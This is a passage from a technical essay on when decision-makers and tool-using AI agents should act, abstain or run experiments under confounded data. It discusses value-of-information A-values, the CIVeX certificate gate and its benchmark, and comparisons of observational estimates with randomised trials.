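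The Nepalese figure shows the method's weakness, because it depends on an implausibly large effect. The worst case behind it is an effect of about 0.7 standard errors, or $26 a month for every $100 transferred. Over a year, a household would gain or lose about three times the amount it received. Epanomeritakis and Viviano also fitted a prior to all 42 results, in which programmes raise monthly consumption by an average of about $3 per $100, with a standard deviation of about $2. Under that prior, another equally imprecise study in Nepal would have almost no value because it would almost never change the decision, and the programme falls from first by A-value to near the bottom.

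In simulations, choosing follow-up studies by A-value led to better results than choosing them by the fitted prior. But the simulations set each programme's true effect equal to its original estimate. That assumption favours the A-value because it treats extreme estimates as real effects, whereas the fitted prior would attribute much of their size to noise. The results of comparable programmes, where they exist, are a reason to doubt very large break-even costs.

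A medical example depends less on implausible effects. Epanomeritakis and Viviano divided 19,285 stroke patients from an aspirin trial into eight groups by age and sex. In every group, the 95% confidence interval for aspirin's effect on six-month survival included zero, so a conventional test would have been inconclusive. They valued a life saved at $14.2 million and assumed that each decision would affect 100,000 future patients. A new trial with 1,000 patients, at an estimated $42 million, was worth running for five groups. For the other three, including men aged 71 to 80, the method recommended giving aspirin without further research.

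### The cost of delay

The A-value leaves out the benefits people miss while waiting for a second study, because those benefits depend on the unknown effect. Epanomeritakis and Viviano consider this omission reasonable if the delay is short compared with how long the policy will operate.

In the cache example, the earlier formula can be used to calculate how short the delay must be. Suppose 10,000 jobs are due, the agent has the uniform prior, and some of the jobs arrive before it has the result of a trial with 35 jobs per arm. If it leaves those jobs uncached, the trial beats caching every job from the start only if fewer than about 5,500 arrive during the wait. If it caches them, which is the better choice under its prior, the limit rises to about 9,200. How much the delay matters therefore depends heavily on what the agent does while waiting, and an agent that treats "off" as the automatic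 fallback will reject some trials that are worth running.

### When the first estimate is confounded

The A-value also assumes that the first estimate is unbiased, which is not true of the estimate from the engineers' logs. With 1,000 logged jobs, the raw difference of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.028, which puts it seven standard errors from zero. Its A-value is therefore almost zero, and an agent that relied on it would turn down even a very cheap trial, although the logs are compatible with any effect from −0.44 to 0.56.

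Running the trial anyway would not correct the mistake if the agent then combined the two estimates using the model's rule. A trial with 100 jobs per arm has a standard error of about 0.066, so the estimate from the logs gets about five and a half times as much weight. The weighted average would be negative only if the cache lowered the success rate in the trial by more than 109 percentage points, which is impossible.

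More logs make the problem worse, because they lower the A-value further without reducing the bias. If the raw difference were close to zero, an agent could make the opposite mistake. The A-value would be positive, and the agent might spend that amount on more logs, which could never be used to determine the sign of the effect.

To correct the calculation, the agent can take only the bounds from the logs and base its decision after the trial on the trial's own estimate. If it caches 56% of jobs without a trial, its largest regret is 0.246 per job. With 100 trial jobs per arm, the largest regret from sampling error is about 0.012. The trial gives a better guarantee as long as it loses fewer than about 0.234 successes per future job, or 2,340 successes for 10,000 jobs. The A-value for the same logs was practically zero. An agent with a defensible limit on the confounding would get a figure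 between these two values. In the earlier example with c = 0.05, the effect had to be positive, so a trial could not change the decision and would have no value.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano allow for bias if its distribution is known, because the decision-maker can then subtract the average bias from the estimate. That correction is not possible here, because the bias in the raw difference could be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.64 and its position in that range cannot be determined from the logs. They list decisions without an unbiased estimate as a subject for future research.

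*Learning What to Learn* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2025), an earlier paper on designing experiments to supplement evidence that may be biased, addresses part of this problem.

The paper's method suits cases where no affordable trial can measure the whole effect. Its example is a school subsidy for every poor household in rural Kenya, which would also change local wages. A small trial could measure how families respond to the money, but researchers would have to estimate the rest from a study of a Mexican programme, whose results might not apply to Kenya.

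The method divides each possible design's sampling variance by the smallest achievable variance, and its worst-case squared bias by the smallest achievable worst-case squared bias. The researcher picks the design whose larger ratio is smallest, which usually makes the two ratios about equal. This rule avoids having to state in advance how biased the outside evidence might be. The cache agent would face a similar problem if it could run a trial on only one cluster and had to rely on the logs for the others.

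If the agent can randomise all live jobs, the trial measures the whole effect, and the logs can only add precision. How much weight they deserve depends on their bias, b. With standard errors s₁ for the logs and s₂ for the trial, the weight on the logs that minimizes the average squared error is

s₂² / (s₁² + s₂² + b²)

If the logs were unbiased, this would be about 85%. In the scenario with light and heavy jobs, where the raw difference is 0.20 and the true effect is −0.05, it is about 6%. The agent can't tell from the logs which weight is right, so deciding on the trial's result alone is safer.

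## A rule that combines the three choices: causal certificates for tool-using agents

CIVeX (Causal Intervention Verifier) combines acting, refusing and experimenting in one procedure. Rovai designed it for language agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to software. Developers already put several safeguards between such an agent and the systems it controls. A schema validator checks that a command has the right format, a policy filter checks that the agent may issue it, and a provenance tracker records where its inputs came from. A command can pass all of these and still make things worse, because none of them tests what the command would cause.

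### From a command to a certificate

CIVeX first turns the proposed command into an action frame, a record with six entries: the tool, the variable the action would change, the value the agent would give it, the outcome that matters, the action's expected cost c, and whether the action is reversible. For the cache agent, the variable is the cache setting, the value is "on" and the outcome is job success. The cost is close to zero, and the action counts as reversible because the agent can turn the cache off again.

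The frame defines a causal question, and the agent may act only with a certificate that answers it. A certificate has seven parts:

- the causal graph the agent relies on, including a dashed arc for any unmeasured common cause;
- a list of assumptions;
- an argument, in a form a program can check, that the effect is identified;
- an estimate of the effect;
- a lower confidence bound, a number that the true effect falls below with a probability of at most α, usually 5%;
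- a digital fingerprint of the data;
- an upper limit on the potential harm.

An auditor can later use these to reconstruct why the action ran. CIVeX issues a certificate only if the effect is identified, the lower bound reaches a set threshold (normally zero) and the action's cost is within a set limit.

### Four rules and four verdicts

CIVeX applies its rules in order:

1. Execute any command that only observes or computes something. Reject any command that is malformed or belongs to a forbidden class.
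2. For each candidate graph, look for a backdoor or frontdoor adjustment that identifies the effect.
3. If every graph identifies the effect, calculate a lower bound from each and take the lowest. Execute the action if that bound reaches the threshold and the cost is within the limit. Otherwise, reject it.
4. If any graph fails to identify the effect, call for an experiment, provided that the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit. Otherwise, abstain.

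Rovai illustrates the rules with an agent that proposes adding an index, which helps a database find records, to a database table. The outcome is the number of milliseconds saved. The logs record the numbers of searches and writes, which affect both whether someone adds an index and how fast the database runs. Adjusting for these numbers gives an estimated saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The action's cost is 0.05, below the limit of 0.5, so CIVeX returns EXECUTE.

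Suppose the graph also contains a dashed arc between the index and the time saved. The data and the regression are unchanged, but the effect is no longer identified, so CIVeX disregards the estimate. It calls for an experiment if the agent can later remove the index, and abstains if not. After a randomised trial, CIVeX runs again on the trial data with the arc deleted from the graph.

The cache's effect is also unidentified, and the cache is cheap and reversible, so CIVeX would call for an experiment there too.

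In principle, a certificate can also rest on an instrument or on a limit to the confounding, but Rovai's program implements only backdoor and frontdoor adjustment. Even if the cache agent could justify the limit c = 0.05 from the first section, the program would still require a trial that would have no value.

### What the two propositions guarantee

Rovai's first proposition concerns agents that act whenever the raw difference in their logs is positive. Call an action a harmful trap if it does harm but looks helpful in the logs, and let p_h be the share of proposed actions that are harmful traps. These agents carry out every trap, so their rate of false executions, meaning harmful actions that they run, is at least p_h. Over H actions, their expected loss is at least

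p_h × H × E[|θ| | harmful trap]

In the world with light and heavy jobs, the cache is a harmful trap. The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of a trap, and it does not show how common traps are.

The second proposition covers CIVeX itself. With a threshold of zero,

P(EXECUTE and θ < 0) ≤ α

The proof relies on CIVeX executing an action only if the lower bound on its effect is zero or higher. CIVeX can therefore execute an action whose true effect is negative only if the bound is above the true effect, which happens with probability at most α. When there are several candidate graphs, only one has to be correct, because the action runs only if the bound from every graph is zero or higher.

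The second proposition needs four assumptions:

- Treating one case does not affect the outcome of another.
- The causal graph is correct.
- Every kind of case has some chance of receiving the action and some chance of not receiving it.
- The estimate converges on the true effect as data accumulate, and the lower bound is valid for the data at hand.

The first proposition needs only the absence of interference and a further assumption that the cases are independent of one another.

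### Two readings of the 5% limit

Rovai states the second proposition as a limit on the joint probability that an action is harmful and CIVeX executes it, but describes it in the abstract and the appendices as a limit per executed action. The proof supports only the joint version, and the difference can be large.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 do very slight harm and 100 are clearly beneficial. Up to 5% of the harmful ones, or 45, could pass the test along with all 100 beneficial ones. CIVeX would then have wrongly executed 4.5% of the proposed actions, which is within the limit. But 45 of the 145 actions it executed, or 31%, would be harmful.

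Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, describe the same confusion among companies that test changes to their websites. Let π be the share of ideas that have no real effect, α the chance that such an idea passes the test, and 1 − β the chance that a good idea passes. The share of winning ideas that have no real effect is

απ / [απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

At Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, about 10% of ideas succeed. With α at 2.5% and a good idea passing 80% of the time, 22% of the apparent successes are false. At CIVeX's α of 5%, the share would be 36%. Kohavi and colleagues recommend that testing platforms report this share, which they estimate from past experiments. An agent's operator could do the same if it recorded how the agent's earlier actions turned out.

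The limit also applies only to a single decision. If an agent proposed the same slightly harmful action 20 times, each time with fresh data, the chance that at least one proposal would pass could be as high as 64%.

### Causal-ToolBench

To test CIVeX, Rovai built Causal-ToolBench, a set of 1,890 simulated decisions about database indexes, service restarts, migrations, caches, log retention and code branches. Roughly half of the actions in each category are beneficial, so an agent can't succeed by learning, for example, that caches usually help. Each case comes with observational records, a causal graph and a known true effect.

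In 1,050 of the cases, any hidden confounding is moderate, and adjusting for the recorded variables approximately recovers the true effect. The other 840 cases have adversarial confounding, which Rovai made strong enough to reverse the apparent effect. For harmful actions, the hidden factor makes both the action and a good outcome more likely. For beneficial actions, it makes one more likely and the other less likely.

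Executing a beneficial action scores |θ| − 0.05, and executing a harmful one scores −|θ| − 0.05, where |θ| is the size of the action's effect. Refusing a harmful action scores |θ|, and refusing a beneficial one scores −0.3|θ|. The table shows the average scores and, in brackets, the share of all cases that were false executions. The oracle knows the true effects. PolicyGate is a simple rule that approves an action if it looks good enough in the observational records.

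| Method | Moderate confounding | Adversarial confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | +2.90 (0%) | +2.76 (0%) |
| CIVeX | +2.29 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |
| CIVeX without experiments | +2.04 (0%) | +0.99 (0%) |
| PolicyGate | +2.90 (0%) | −0.27 (28.3%) |
| Always abstain | +1.43 (0%) | +0.99 (0%) |
| Approve every valid command | −0.64 (50.3%) | −0.03 (45.5%) |

CIVeX made no false executions in either set. Under adversarial confounding, it earned about 81% of the oracle's score. That figure overstates how well it did, because always abstaining earns 36%. CIVeX achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over always abstaining when confounding was adversarial, and 59% when it was moderate.

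The floor is high because refusing a harmful action earns as much as executing an equally beneficial one. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) discusses this problem for an earlier family of algorithms, which return "No Solution Found" when there are too few data to guarantee safe behaviour. The user then keeps the existing solution. An algorithm that always returned this answer would count as safe, so the paper advises designers to give it a low score. *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026), a follow-up to the CIVeX paper, acknowledges this line of work as CIVeX's nearest ancestor, which the original paper omitted.

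The absence of false executions is also weaker evidence than it looks. If no errors occur in n independent cases, the statistical "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate, with 95% confidence. For 1,890 cases, that is 0.16%. But Rovai generated the cases in seven batches, and cases in the same batch may not be independent. If we count batches instead, the limit is 3/7, meaning that up to about 43% of batches could contain an error. Rovai recommends this more cautious figure for generalising beyond the benchmark.

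The effects in the adversarial cases are also large. According to the follow-up's description of the simulator, harmful actions have average effects between −2.5 and −3.5, depending on the group. Each trial has 500 observations, which gives a standard error of about 0.24. A typical harmful action is at least ten standard errors below zero, so almost any sensible analysis of the trial would reject it. The 5% limit matters most for actions with effects near zero, and these cases include practically none.

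### How much the trial contributes

Under adversarial confounding, CIVeX's entire improvement over always abstaining comes from its experiments. When Rovai replaced every call for an experiment with abstention, the score fell from +2.23 to +0.99, the same as always abstaining. Under moderate confounding, CIVeX kept most of its advantage without experiments, scoring +2.04 compared with +1.43 for always abstaining.

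Rovai acknowledges that the experiments are idealised. The simulator supplies a second set of records in which a coin toss assigned the action. These records cover the same kinds of cases, arrive without delay and have no missing results. In the follow-up, each trial costs 0.05, about 2% of a typical effect. The result therefore shows that CIVeX can detect when it needs a trial and use a nearly perfect one well, but not how it would perform with the slow, expensive or incomplete trials that many agents would have to use.

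The follow-up reran the adversarial simulator with 1,050 cases, and trials were available for only 70.6% of actions. CIVeX ran 741 trials and abstained in the other 309 cases. It executed no action based on observational records alone, and it did not execute 28.1% of the beneficial actions.

Most of the loss from this caution came from refusing beneficial actions for which no trial was available. Rovai also ran a version in which the hidden factor had no influence on anything. CIVeX scored +2.79 with a graph that correctly left the factor out and +2.27 with a graph that allowed for it. The 741 trials account for only about 0.035 of that 0.52 difference, and the refusals account for nearly all the rest. For an agent in this position, making more actions testable would improve the score far more than reducing the loss from each test.

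### When the graph is incomplete or wrong

CIVeX takes its graph as given. In one test, Rovai removed some or all of the recorded confounders from the graph and added a dashed arc in their place. CIVeX still made no false executions. Removing a quarter of the confounders changed nothing, but removing half or all of them cut the share of cases in which CIVeX correctly executed an action from 32.4% to 17.9%, and the average score from +2.28 to +1.84.

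This test covers only graphs that mark what they leave out with a dashed arc. The arc indicates that CIVeX can't rely on the records, so CIVeX calls for a trial or abstains. Rovai concedes in the follow-up that the test does not cover graphs that are wrong, and that the guarantee does not hold for them.

The assumption that the graph is correct is a strong one. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, note that people rarely know the true causal relationships, so they struggle to judge a proposed graph. As a partial remedy, they test graphs against unusual events. Weak anomalies rarely cause strong ones, so a graph is suspect if it can explain an extreme event only as the result of a mild one. This check might suit computing operations, where outages and sudden slowdowns leave records, but a graph that passes it could still be wrong.

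Rovai's proposed safeguards are mostly organisational. Experts would draft the graph, and the operator would check it against trials not used to build it. The operator would then store signed and dated versions, monitor the data for changes and recheck the graph when they occur. The original paper supplies none of this infrastructure, and Rovai lists tampering with graphs and revoking outdated certificates among the unsolved problems. A certificate still has some value without these safeguards, because it records the assumption that someone would need to challenge. But it shifts much of the difficulty of the decision to drawing the graph.

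### Checks on other data

Rovai also tested CIVeX on data outside Causal-ToolBench. The largest test used IHDP, a benchmark based on an American programme for premature infants with low birth weight. It had 7,470 cases, 93.5% of which would benefit from treatment. CIVeX correctly treated 93.4% of all cases. Ten of its executions were false, or 0.14%, compared with 6.5% if it had treated everyone.

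This is good evidence that CIVeX's estimates work when the records contain the right variables, but it is not evidence about hidden confounding. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) explains that the benchmark's designers took real characteristics of 747 infants and simulated outcomes from them, without trying to mimic a specific realistic pattern of responses. They introduced bias by leaving out the treated infants of nonwhite mothers. CIVeX received all 25 recorded characteristics. When it called for an experiment, the test supplied the true effect, so those cases could not produce an error. Without experiments, CIVeX made the same number of false executions but correctly treated only 88.3% of cases.

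Another test used Open Bandit, a set of real records from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO, which had chosen some recommendations with an algorithm and others at random. Rovai counted an item as worth recommending if its click rate in the random data was above average, and had enough data to judge 48 items. CIVeX and a simple rule based on the algorithm's click rates each made the right decision on 56.2% of the items. CIVeX made no false executions, while half of the simple rule's recommendations were wrong.

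These figures imply that CIVeX recommended nothing. Of the simple rule's 16 recommendations, eight were false executions and eight were correct. The rule judged 27 items correctly in total, so it must also have correctly refused 19. That makes 8 + 19 = 27 bad items. CIVeX made no false executions, so it refused all 27. Since it also judged exactly 27 items correctly, it must have refused the 21 good ones too. Rovai takes the result as confirmation that the record of no false executions carries over to real production data, but always abstaining would have produced the same result.

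Finally, Rovai applied CIVeX's estimation method to a randomised trial of an American job-training programme. The method estimated that the programme raised earnings by $1,676, close to the trial's own figure of $1,794. The lower bound was $626, so CIVeX would have approved the programme. Because training was assigned at random, this tested the method's arithmetic more than its ability to handle confounding.

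### Calling for trials without pricing them

CIVeX decides whether to experiment based on the action's cost and whether the action is reversible, which it treats as a yes-or-no question. It does not consider what the trial would cost or how many future decisions would benefit. It would select a trial of the cache whether ten or ten million jobs were due. Under the previous section's assumptions, a trial is not worthwhile for fewer than about 200 future jobs.

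The rule can also refuse trials that are worth running. If an action's cost is just above the limit, CIVeX abstains no matter how much the company could gain from learning the effect. Comparing the trial's cost with the value of information would avoid both mistakes, but that requires a prior or a worst-case calculation, and a certificate contains neither.

Rovai tested whether the results depended on the scoring by trying 20 combinations, with the cost of a trial ranging from 0 to 1 and the penalty for missing a beneficial action from 0 to |θ|. CIVeX always scored higher than abstaining and, under adversarial confounding, always scored higher than PolicyGate. This shows that the ranking is stable on the benchmark, but not that each trial was worth its cost. Even a cost of 1 is fairly low compared with typical effects of 2 to 3.5.

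### Rejecting what is only imprecise

When the effect is identified, CIVeX can execute or reject the action but can't call for an experiment. Suppose the cache agent's logs recorded everything that guided the engineers but covered few jobs, and the adjusted estimate was a gain of five points with a standard error of 6.6. CIVeX would reject the cache because the lower bound would be 5 − 1.645 × 6.6, or about −5.9 points. REJECT therefore covers both actions the data show to be harmful and actions the data have not yet shown to be helpful.

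Oddly, the same agent can gather better evidence if it is less sure of its graph. If it suspected that the engineers had also considered something the logs left out, it would add a dashed arc to the graph. The effect would then be unidentified, and CIVeX would call for a trial. If the agent trusts its graph, it has to give up on the cache.

*ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for setting retail prices. Unlike CIVeX, it marks a case as a candidate for an experiment with independently assigned prices when past price variation can't resolve the effect of a price change. It has separate verdicts for problems that an experiment alone wouldn't fix. CIVeX could adopt this approach by sending an action to rule 4 whenever the range of plausible effects includes zero.

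The strict threshold also applies after a trial. Suppose the agent tests 100 cached and 100 uncached jobs, and the cache raises the true success rate from 65% to 70%. CIVeX would approve the cache only if the estimated gain exceeded about 11 percentage points, which would happen about 19% of the time. An agent that turned the cache on whenever the estimated gain was positive would do so about 78% of the time. If the cache instead lowered the true rate by five points, CIVeX would approve it less than 1% of the time, compared with 22% for the other agent.

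If both possibilities were equally likely, wrong decisions would lose an average of about 20 successes per thousand future jobs under CIVeX and about 11 under following the sign. CIVeX would need roughly 1,080 trial jobs per arm to have an 80% chance of approving the helpful cache.

The benchmark's scoring does not justify so much caution. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, executing an action instead of refusing it gains 1.3|θ| when it helps and loses 2|θ| when it harms. Ignoring the small cost, executing is better once the probability that the action helps exceeds 2/3.3, or about 61%. For an agent that starts with a flat prior, requiring a 5% lower bound above zero means requiring a 95% probability that the action helps. Rovai argues that avoiding false executions should be a hard constraint. Under adversarial confounding, on a separate score that disqualifies any method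 with a false execution, CIVeX was the only method to beat always abstaining, excluding the oracle and language models used as verifiers. Such a constraint is reasonable for deleting a customer's data, but it is hard to defend for turning on a cache that the agent can turn off again.

### When a simpler gate does better

Under moderate confounding, PolicyGate made the right decision in every case and matched the oracle's score of +2.90, while CIVeX scored +2.29. CIVeX correctly executed actions in 29.6% of cases, although 49.7% of the actions were beneficial. An agent that knew its records were only moderately confounded would do better to trust them.

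PolicyGate's advantage disappears as confounding grows. Rovai varied the strength of the hidden factor in the adversarial simulator, where 2.5 is the standard setting.

| Strength of hidden factor | PolicyGate's false executions | PolicyGate's score | CIVeX's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | +2.75 | +2.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | +2.65 | +2.24 |
| 2.0 | 5.1% | +1.92 | +2.24 |
| 2.5 | 30.5% | −0.42 | +2.24 |
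| 4.0 | 45.6% | −1.80 | +2.24 |

CIVeX never relied on the confounded records, so its score did not change. PolicyGate did better than CIVeX up to a confounding strength of 1.5 and worse from 2.0 onwards. An agent can't measure that strength from its logs, so it can't use this table to choose between the two methods.

Rovai calls the adversarial cases adversarial by definition, since the simulator sets the hidden factor to work against the truth. PolicyGate was right in only 24% of them, so an agent that did the opposite of what it recommended would have been right in 76%. Real confounding is unlikely to mislead so consistently.

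The better method on average depends on how often such cases occur. If a share x of an agent's decisions resembled the adversarial cases and the rest resembled the moderate ones, CIVeX would have the higher average score when

2.29(1 − x) + 2.23x > 2.90(1 − x) − 0.27x

This is true if x is above about 0.20. Rovai chose the benchmark's proportions, so its results can't show whether x is above that level in real workflows.

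## How often observational data mislead about an action

Whether an agent should trust its records depends on how often estimates from similar records are wrong. Researchers measure this by taking an action tested in a randomised trial, estimating its effect again from observational records, and comparing the two results.

### Job training

Robert LaLonde made the best-known comparison of this kind in 1986, as Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. A randomised trial of an American programme, which offered people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training, had shown that the training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and adjusted for differences such as age and education. Many of the adjusted estimates were large and negative,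 with modest standard errors. An analyst without the trial could have concluded with some confidence that the training reduced earnings, and tests of how well each model fitted the data did little to reveal the error.

The survey groups were very different from the trainees. Men in the survey groups earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the group, compared with $3,000 for men in the trial. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record and discarded survey respondents who did not resemble the trainees. Their estimates came close to the trial's result of $1,794 for this subsample.

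Imbens and Xu find that modern methods largely agree once the groups are comparable. But the methods also tend to produce a nonzero estimate of the training's effect on earnings from before it began, when the true effect was zero. The groups therefore still differed in some unrecorded way, and the match with the trial may be partly luck.

Young and Dillon (2026) repeated the exercise with four methods in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. With one survey, all four estimated gains of between $1,100 and $2,400. With the other, three estimated gains of around $1,000 and the fourth estimated a loss of about $1,300.

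### Advertising and software

LaLonde's study covered one programme. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, many with several outcomes, for a total of 1,673 comparisons. For each experiment, they ignored the control group and compared users who saw the ad with users who were targeted but never saw it. They adjusted for more than 5,000 recorded features using two methods, matching and double machine learning. Matching compares users with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome, then estimates the effect from the variation in exposure and outcome that the predictions leave unexplained.

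The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of each outcome among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjustment reduced the error of a raw comparison in roughly four-fifths of cases, but usually left much of it. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses rapid auctions to decide who sees an ad and does not keep the details of each auction, so the records lack much of what determined exposure. The cache agent's records similarly lack the engineers' reasons.

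Most of these errors exaggerated a real benefit, which can still lead to a bad decision because ads cost money. At the median figures, an advertiser that needed a 15% lift in purchases to break even would run the campaign and lose money. Some estimates also had the wrong sign. Gordon and colleagues sorted the purchase results into ten groups by the size of the trial's effect. The median effect was positive in nine groups, and in eight of those, at least a quarter of the double machine learning estimates were negative.

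Young and Dillon's main study is closer to the cache example. In December 2022 Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of computers, while other users could turn it on themselves. The people who opted in used their computers more, which could also affect performance. For a general measure of performance, careful adjustment recovered the trial's result. For the outcome the feature was meant to change, the best observational estimate was a 54% fall, compared with 43% in the trial, and adjustment barely improved on the raw difference. Both the raw and adjusted estimates had the right sign, so an agent that only had to decide whether the feature reduced that outcome would have been correct.

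Other evidence from industry is less reassuring. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied how many ads its listeners heard. Observational estimates of the long-term effects were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when analysts used rich control variables or instrumental variables. *Post Launch Evaluation of Policies in a High-Dimensional Setting* (2025) compared the results of six large experiments with estimates that used unaffected cases to predict what would have happened without the intervention. Machine learning introduced bias that could change the conclusions, though corrections were possible.

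### Drug trials

Medical researchers have developed a stricter approach called trial emulation. They write a trial protocol, including who is eligible, which treatments to compare and how long to follow patients, and then apply it to existing records. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims, matching patients on more than 100 characteristics (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023).

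The correlation between the results of the trials and those of their emulations was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose designs the claims data could reproduce closely and 0.53 for the other 16, but the researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results.

The sign of an estimate matters more for a decision than the correlation. Among the trials with a single pooled estimate to compare, 16 found a clear effect. The adjusted estimates from the claims data had the opposite sign for three of these (19%, 95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 46%). In the worst error, a treatment for chronic lung disease lowered the risk of the main outcome by 15% in the trial but appeared to raise it by 13% in the claims data. Without adjustment, the claims data also gave the wrong sign for three of the 16. Adjustment corrected the sign for an osteoporosis drug but made it wrong for a heart-failure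 drug.

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation was lower, at 0.58, though it rose to 0.83 for the 62 closest emulations. In 21% of pairs, the emulation and the trial differed by more than sampling error would readily explain, when chance alone would produce about 5%. The errors mostly cancelled out, so on average the emulations' risk ratios were only 3% lower than the trials', but that average is little help to someone making a single decision.

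Observational data agree less well with trials when the comparisons are less selective. In *Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Kumar, Guss and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce the results of 141 cancer trials using a national registry.

| Registry result after adjustment for recorded factors | Trial found a clear difference in survival (49) | Trial found no clear difference (92) |
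|---|---|---|
| Clear difference, same direction as the trial | 30 | – |
| Clear difference, opposite direction | 1 | – |
| Clear difference, either direction | 31 | 57 |
| No clear difference | 18 | 35 |

The registry seldom favoured the treatment that the trial had found inferior. But it showed a clear difference about as often when the trial had found none (62%) as when the trial had found one (63%), so a clear difference in the registry was almost no evidence of a real one. Some of the 92 trials may have been too small to detect real effects, since the median trial had 396 patients and the median registry analysis had 6,543. Even so, a hospital would have little reason to pay for a costly treatment based on such a result.

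Observational studies not designed to copy a trial can differ more from trial results. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* drew on 29 reviews and found that in 17.6% of comparisons, observational studies and trials estimated effects in opposite directions and the difference was statistically significant. For existing drugs that doctors tried against COVID-19, *Totality of evidence of the effectiveness of repurposed therapies for COVID‐19* reports 21% lower odds of death in non-randomised studies, but only 5% lower odds in trials, which was not clearly different from no effect.

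An observational estimate can also count as agreeing with a trial when the two differ widely. *Target trial emulation studies in oncology* found that all ten emulations it could check agreed with their trials, meaning that each emulation's estimate fell within its trial's confidence interval. In one of the ten, the trial estimated a 39% reduction in risk and the emulation estimated an 11% increase. They counted as agreeing only because the trial was so imprecise that its confidence interval included both estimates.

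### How many proposed changes help

An agent also needs to know how often similar actions help. Companies that test changes to their websites and software have published some figures on this.

According to Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016), a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft produced a statistically significant improvement, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things significantly worse. Most other published success rates are lower. GrowthBook's *Designing AB Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth* gives 15% for Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and attributes Microsoft's higher overall rate to refining ideas before testing them. AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club* reports that 20 of 250 ideas (8%) for improving Airbnb's search helped, although together they raised the booking rate by 6%. Optimizely, which sells testing software, reports a rate of about 12% across its customers.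 Stitch Fix's *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas* (2021) cites a Google figure of about 4%.

These numbers are rough. Some date from as early as 2007, and a few are executives' impressions. A "success" usually means a statistically significant gain, which leaves out small improvements the test missed and includes some false positives. Still, all of these success rates are well below the 56% chance of helping that the uniform prior in the earlier sections gave the cache, even though the teams behind these ideas thought them good enough to build.

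Most of the figures combine ideas that had no effect with ideas that did harm. Only Microsoft's separates the two, which is an important distinction.

### Combining the two rates

Suppose that any change the agent considers raises the success rate by five points, lowers it by five points or does nothing. Let h be the share of changes that help and b the share that harm. The records favour a helpful change with probability r and a harmful one with probability 1 − r, and they favour half of the changes that do nothing. If the records favour a particular change, the probability that it helps is

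hr / [hr + b(1 − r) + (1 − h − b)/2]

The table sets r to 81%, from the 13 correct signs out of 16 in RCT-DUPLICATE, and to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. The 50% value gives the same answer as records that make every change look beneficial, which is a risk when bias is strongly upward, as it was in the Facebook data. For the success rate, the table uses Microsoft's equal thirds and a more typical 10%, assuming that half of the other 90% do harm.

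The last column is for a trial with 1,000 jobs per arm, which would give the correct sign for a five-point effect about 99% of the time. At the earlier rate of one success lost per trial job, the trial loses 2,000 successes.

| Changes that help | Records' accuracy | Chance of help / harm if records favour the change | Expected gain from acting, per 1,000 jobs | Value of knowing the effect, per 1,000 jobs | Future jobs needed to repay the trial |
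|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 81% | 54% / 12.5% | +20.8 | 6.3 | 320,000 |
| 33% | 50% | 33% / 33% | 0 | 16.7 | 120,000 |
| 10% | 81% | 21% / 22% | −0.4 | 10.4 | 190,000 |
| 10% | 50% | 10% / 45% | −17.5 | 5.0 | 400,000 |

In the first row, the agent should act on its records unless it expects more than about 320,000 jobs, enough to justify a trial. In the last row, it should abstain unless it expects more than about 400,000. In the middle rows, acting and abstaining are almost equally good, so a trial is worthwhile with far fewer jobs. When few changes help, poor records therefore strengthen the case for abstaining rather than for a trial.

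The third row depends heavily on the assumed share of harmful changes. If 10% of changes helped, 10% harmed and 80% did nothing, favourable records with 81% accuracy would make acting worth about 6 extra successes per 1,000 jobs. An agent that knew only its company's success rate could not tell which of these two cases applied. Companies that want automated systems to make these decisions should record how often changes do harm as well as how often they succeed.

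### Selection and transfer

The 81% is probably too favourable for most uses. Wang and Schneeweiss chose trials for which the claims data recorded the main confounders, and abandoned candidates that failed their checks. The Facebook results cover only advertisers that chose to experiment. People seldom run trials of actions whose benefits seem obvious or whose risks seem unacceptable, so comparisons with trials provide little evidence about such actions.

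The researchers also usually knew the trial's result in advance. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that every emulation in their review came after the trial's publication, and that only 35% of the studies had a publicly registered protocol. An analyst who knows the result may, even unintentionally, favor choices that reproduce it. RCT-DUPLICATE guarded against this by registering its protocols before comparing outcomes. For two trials, it also finished the emulation before the trial's results were published, and both emulations got the direction of the effect right.

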